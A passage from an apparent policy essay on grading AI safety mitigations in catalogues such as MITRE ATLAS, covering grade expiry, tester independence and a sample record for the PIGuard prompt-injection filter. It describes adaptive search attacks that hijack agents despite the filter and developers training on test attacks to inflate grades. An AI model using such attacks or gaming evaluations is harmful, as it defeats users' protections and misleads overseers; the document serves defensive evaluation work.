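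Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between kinds of regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with AI. But they treat it as a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, such as requirements to report incidents or commission independent risk assessments, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals of this kind, and Saeri and colleagues took 15 of the MIT database's entries from their paper.

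Their example of the Challenger space shuttle also supports careful grading. The shuttle had launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and they report that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. If the launches were independent, nine successes were compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so an accurate grade of that record would have supported caution.

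### Measures with no attack success rate

Most of the mitigations in the MIT database are organisational measures, such as whistleblower policies, which can't be tested by jailbreaking. Saeri and colleagues found that conditions such as "safety culture" don't easily translate into separate actions. A grading scheme based on attack tests could make these measures look worthless next to a filter with a high success rate.

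Some organisational measures have countable outcomes. A company could record how many days it takes to fix a reported jailbreak, or how many planted warnings reach somebody with the authority to stop a release. An assessor can grade those claims using the same reasons, except the one about static tests. Where no sensible outcome exists, the grade field should read "outside this scheme", so that nobody mistakes a blank for a bad grade.

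Reviewers can also check whether a developer has said what would count as success. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 50% on a criterion of this kind, partly because it described only "potential" ways of assessing its safeguards. Such a score may be the best available for some mitigations, but it belongs in a separate column from measured effects because it rates the quality of a plan.

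### Old grades and developers who aim for them

A grade can go out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. A filter's grade would lapse after events such as a new version of the filter or the model, a new tool for the agent, or a published attack that defeats it. The grade for a read-only permission could last for years, since it would lapse mainly when the settings change.

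A grade can go out of date even when the product hasn't changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much easier to hijack when the attacker was a stronger model. An assessor should therefore also void grades for resisting determined attackers when a much more capable attacking model comes out. That means frequent retesting, which automated attackers make more affordable. If nobody can pay for it, the catalogue should show the old grade as expired.

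Once buyers look at grades, developers will try to get better ones. This does no harm if the only way to do so is to survive a strong independent attack, but it is a problem when a developer can train a model on the test's attacks or hire a lenient tester. To prevent such training, testers can keep some attacks secret and write new ones for each product. Clymer and colleagues add that the attackers should earn large rewards for succeeding and own no shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that stop companies from picking whichever auditor is likely to favour them.

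A tester whose income depends on a few large developers still has a reason to please them, even under a standard contract. The published grade should include the name of whoever paid for the test, so that readers can judge whether the payment may have influenced the result.

### Fields a catalogue would need to add

ATLAS needs a record for each named defence, placed under the entry it belongs to. This example uses PIGuard and the results from Nasr and colleagues:

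| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry and named defence | Guardrails (M0020), PIGuard, with its version |
| Claim | Lowers the share of test cases in which an injection hijacks an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Effect | Fixed attack, from 30% to 0%; adaptive attack, from 100% to 71% |
| Cost to users | Ordinary tasks completed, from 74% to 39% |
| Attacker | For the adaptive attack, a search program with up to 800 tries per case that could see the filter's confidence score |
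| Certainty, with reasons | High that it doesn't stop this attacker; moderate that it reduces casual attacks, because the fixed test used one template |
| Sources | Nasr and colleagues, independent of PIGuard's developers; who paid; any other tests, including failed attacks |
| Date and expiry | October 2025; void after a change of filter or model, or when a much stronger attacker appears |
| Recommendation | Use against casual attacks if the lost tasks are acceptable; don't rely on it to protect money or secrets |

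MITRE wouldn't have to run tests to fill this in. Barcha Correia and colleagues' review already includes some of the information, such as whether each defence works with any model. Someone would still have to add information on the attackers, the drawbacks for users and, above all, later tests by other people. The work could start with the 24 defences in the count above.

A catalogue also needs a way to mark measures that readers should stop using. In MITRE's CWE schema, the value "Discouraged Common Practice" marks mitigations that people often try but that are known to be ineffective or highly risky. If ATLAS had the same value, MITRE could keep defensive distillation in the entry on hardening predictive models and warn readers against it there.
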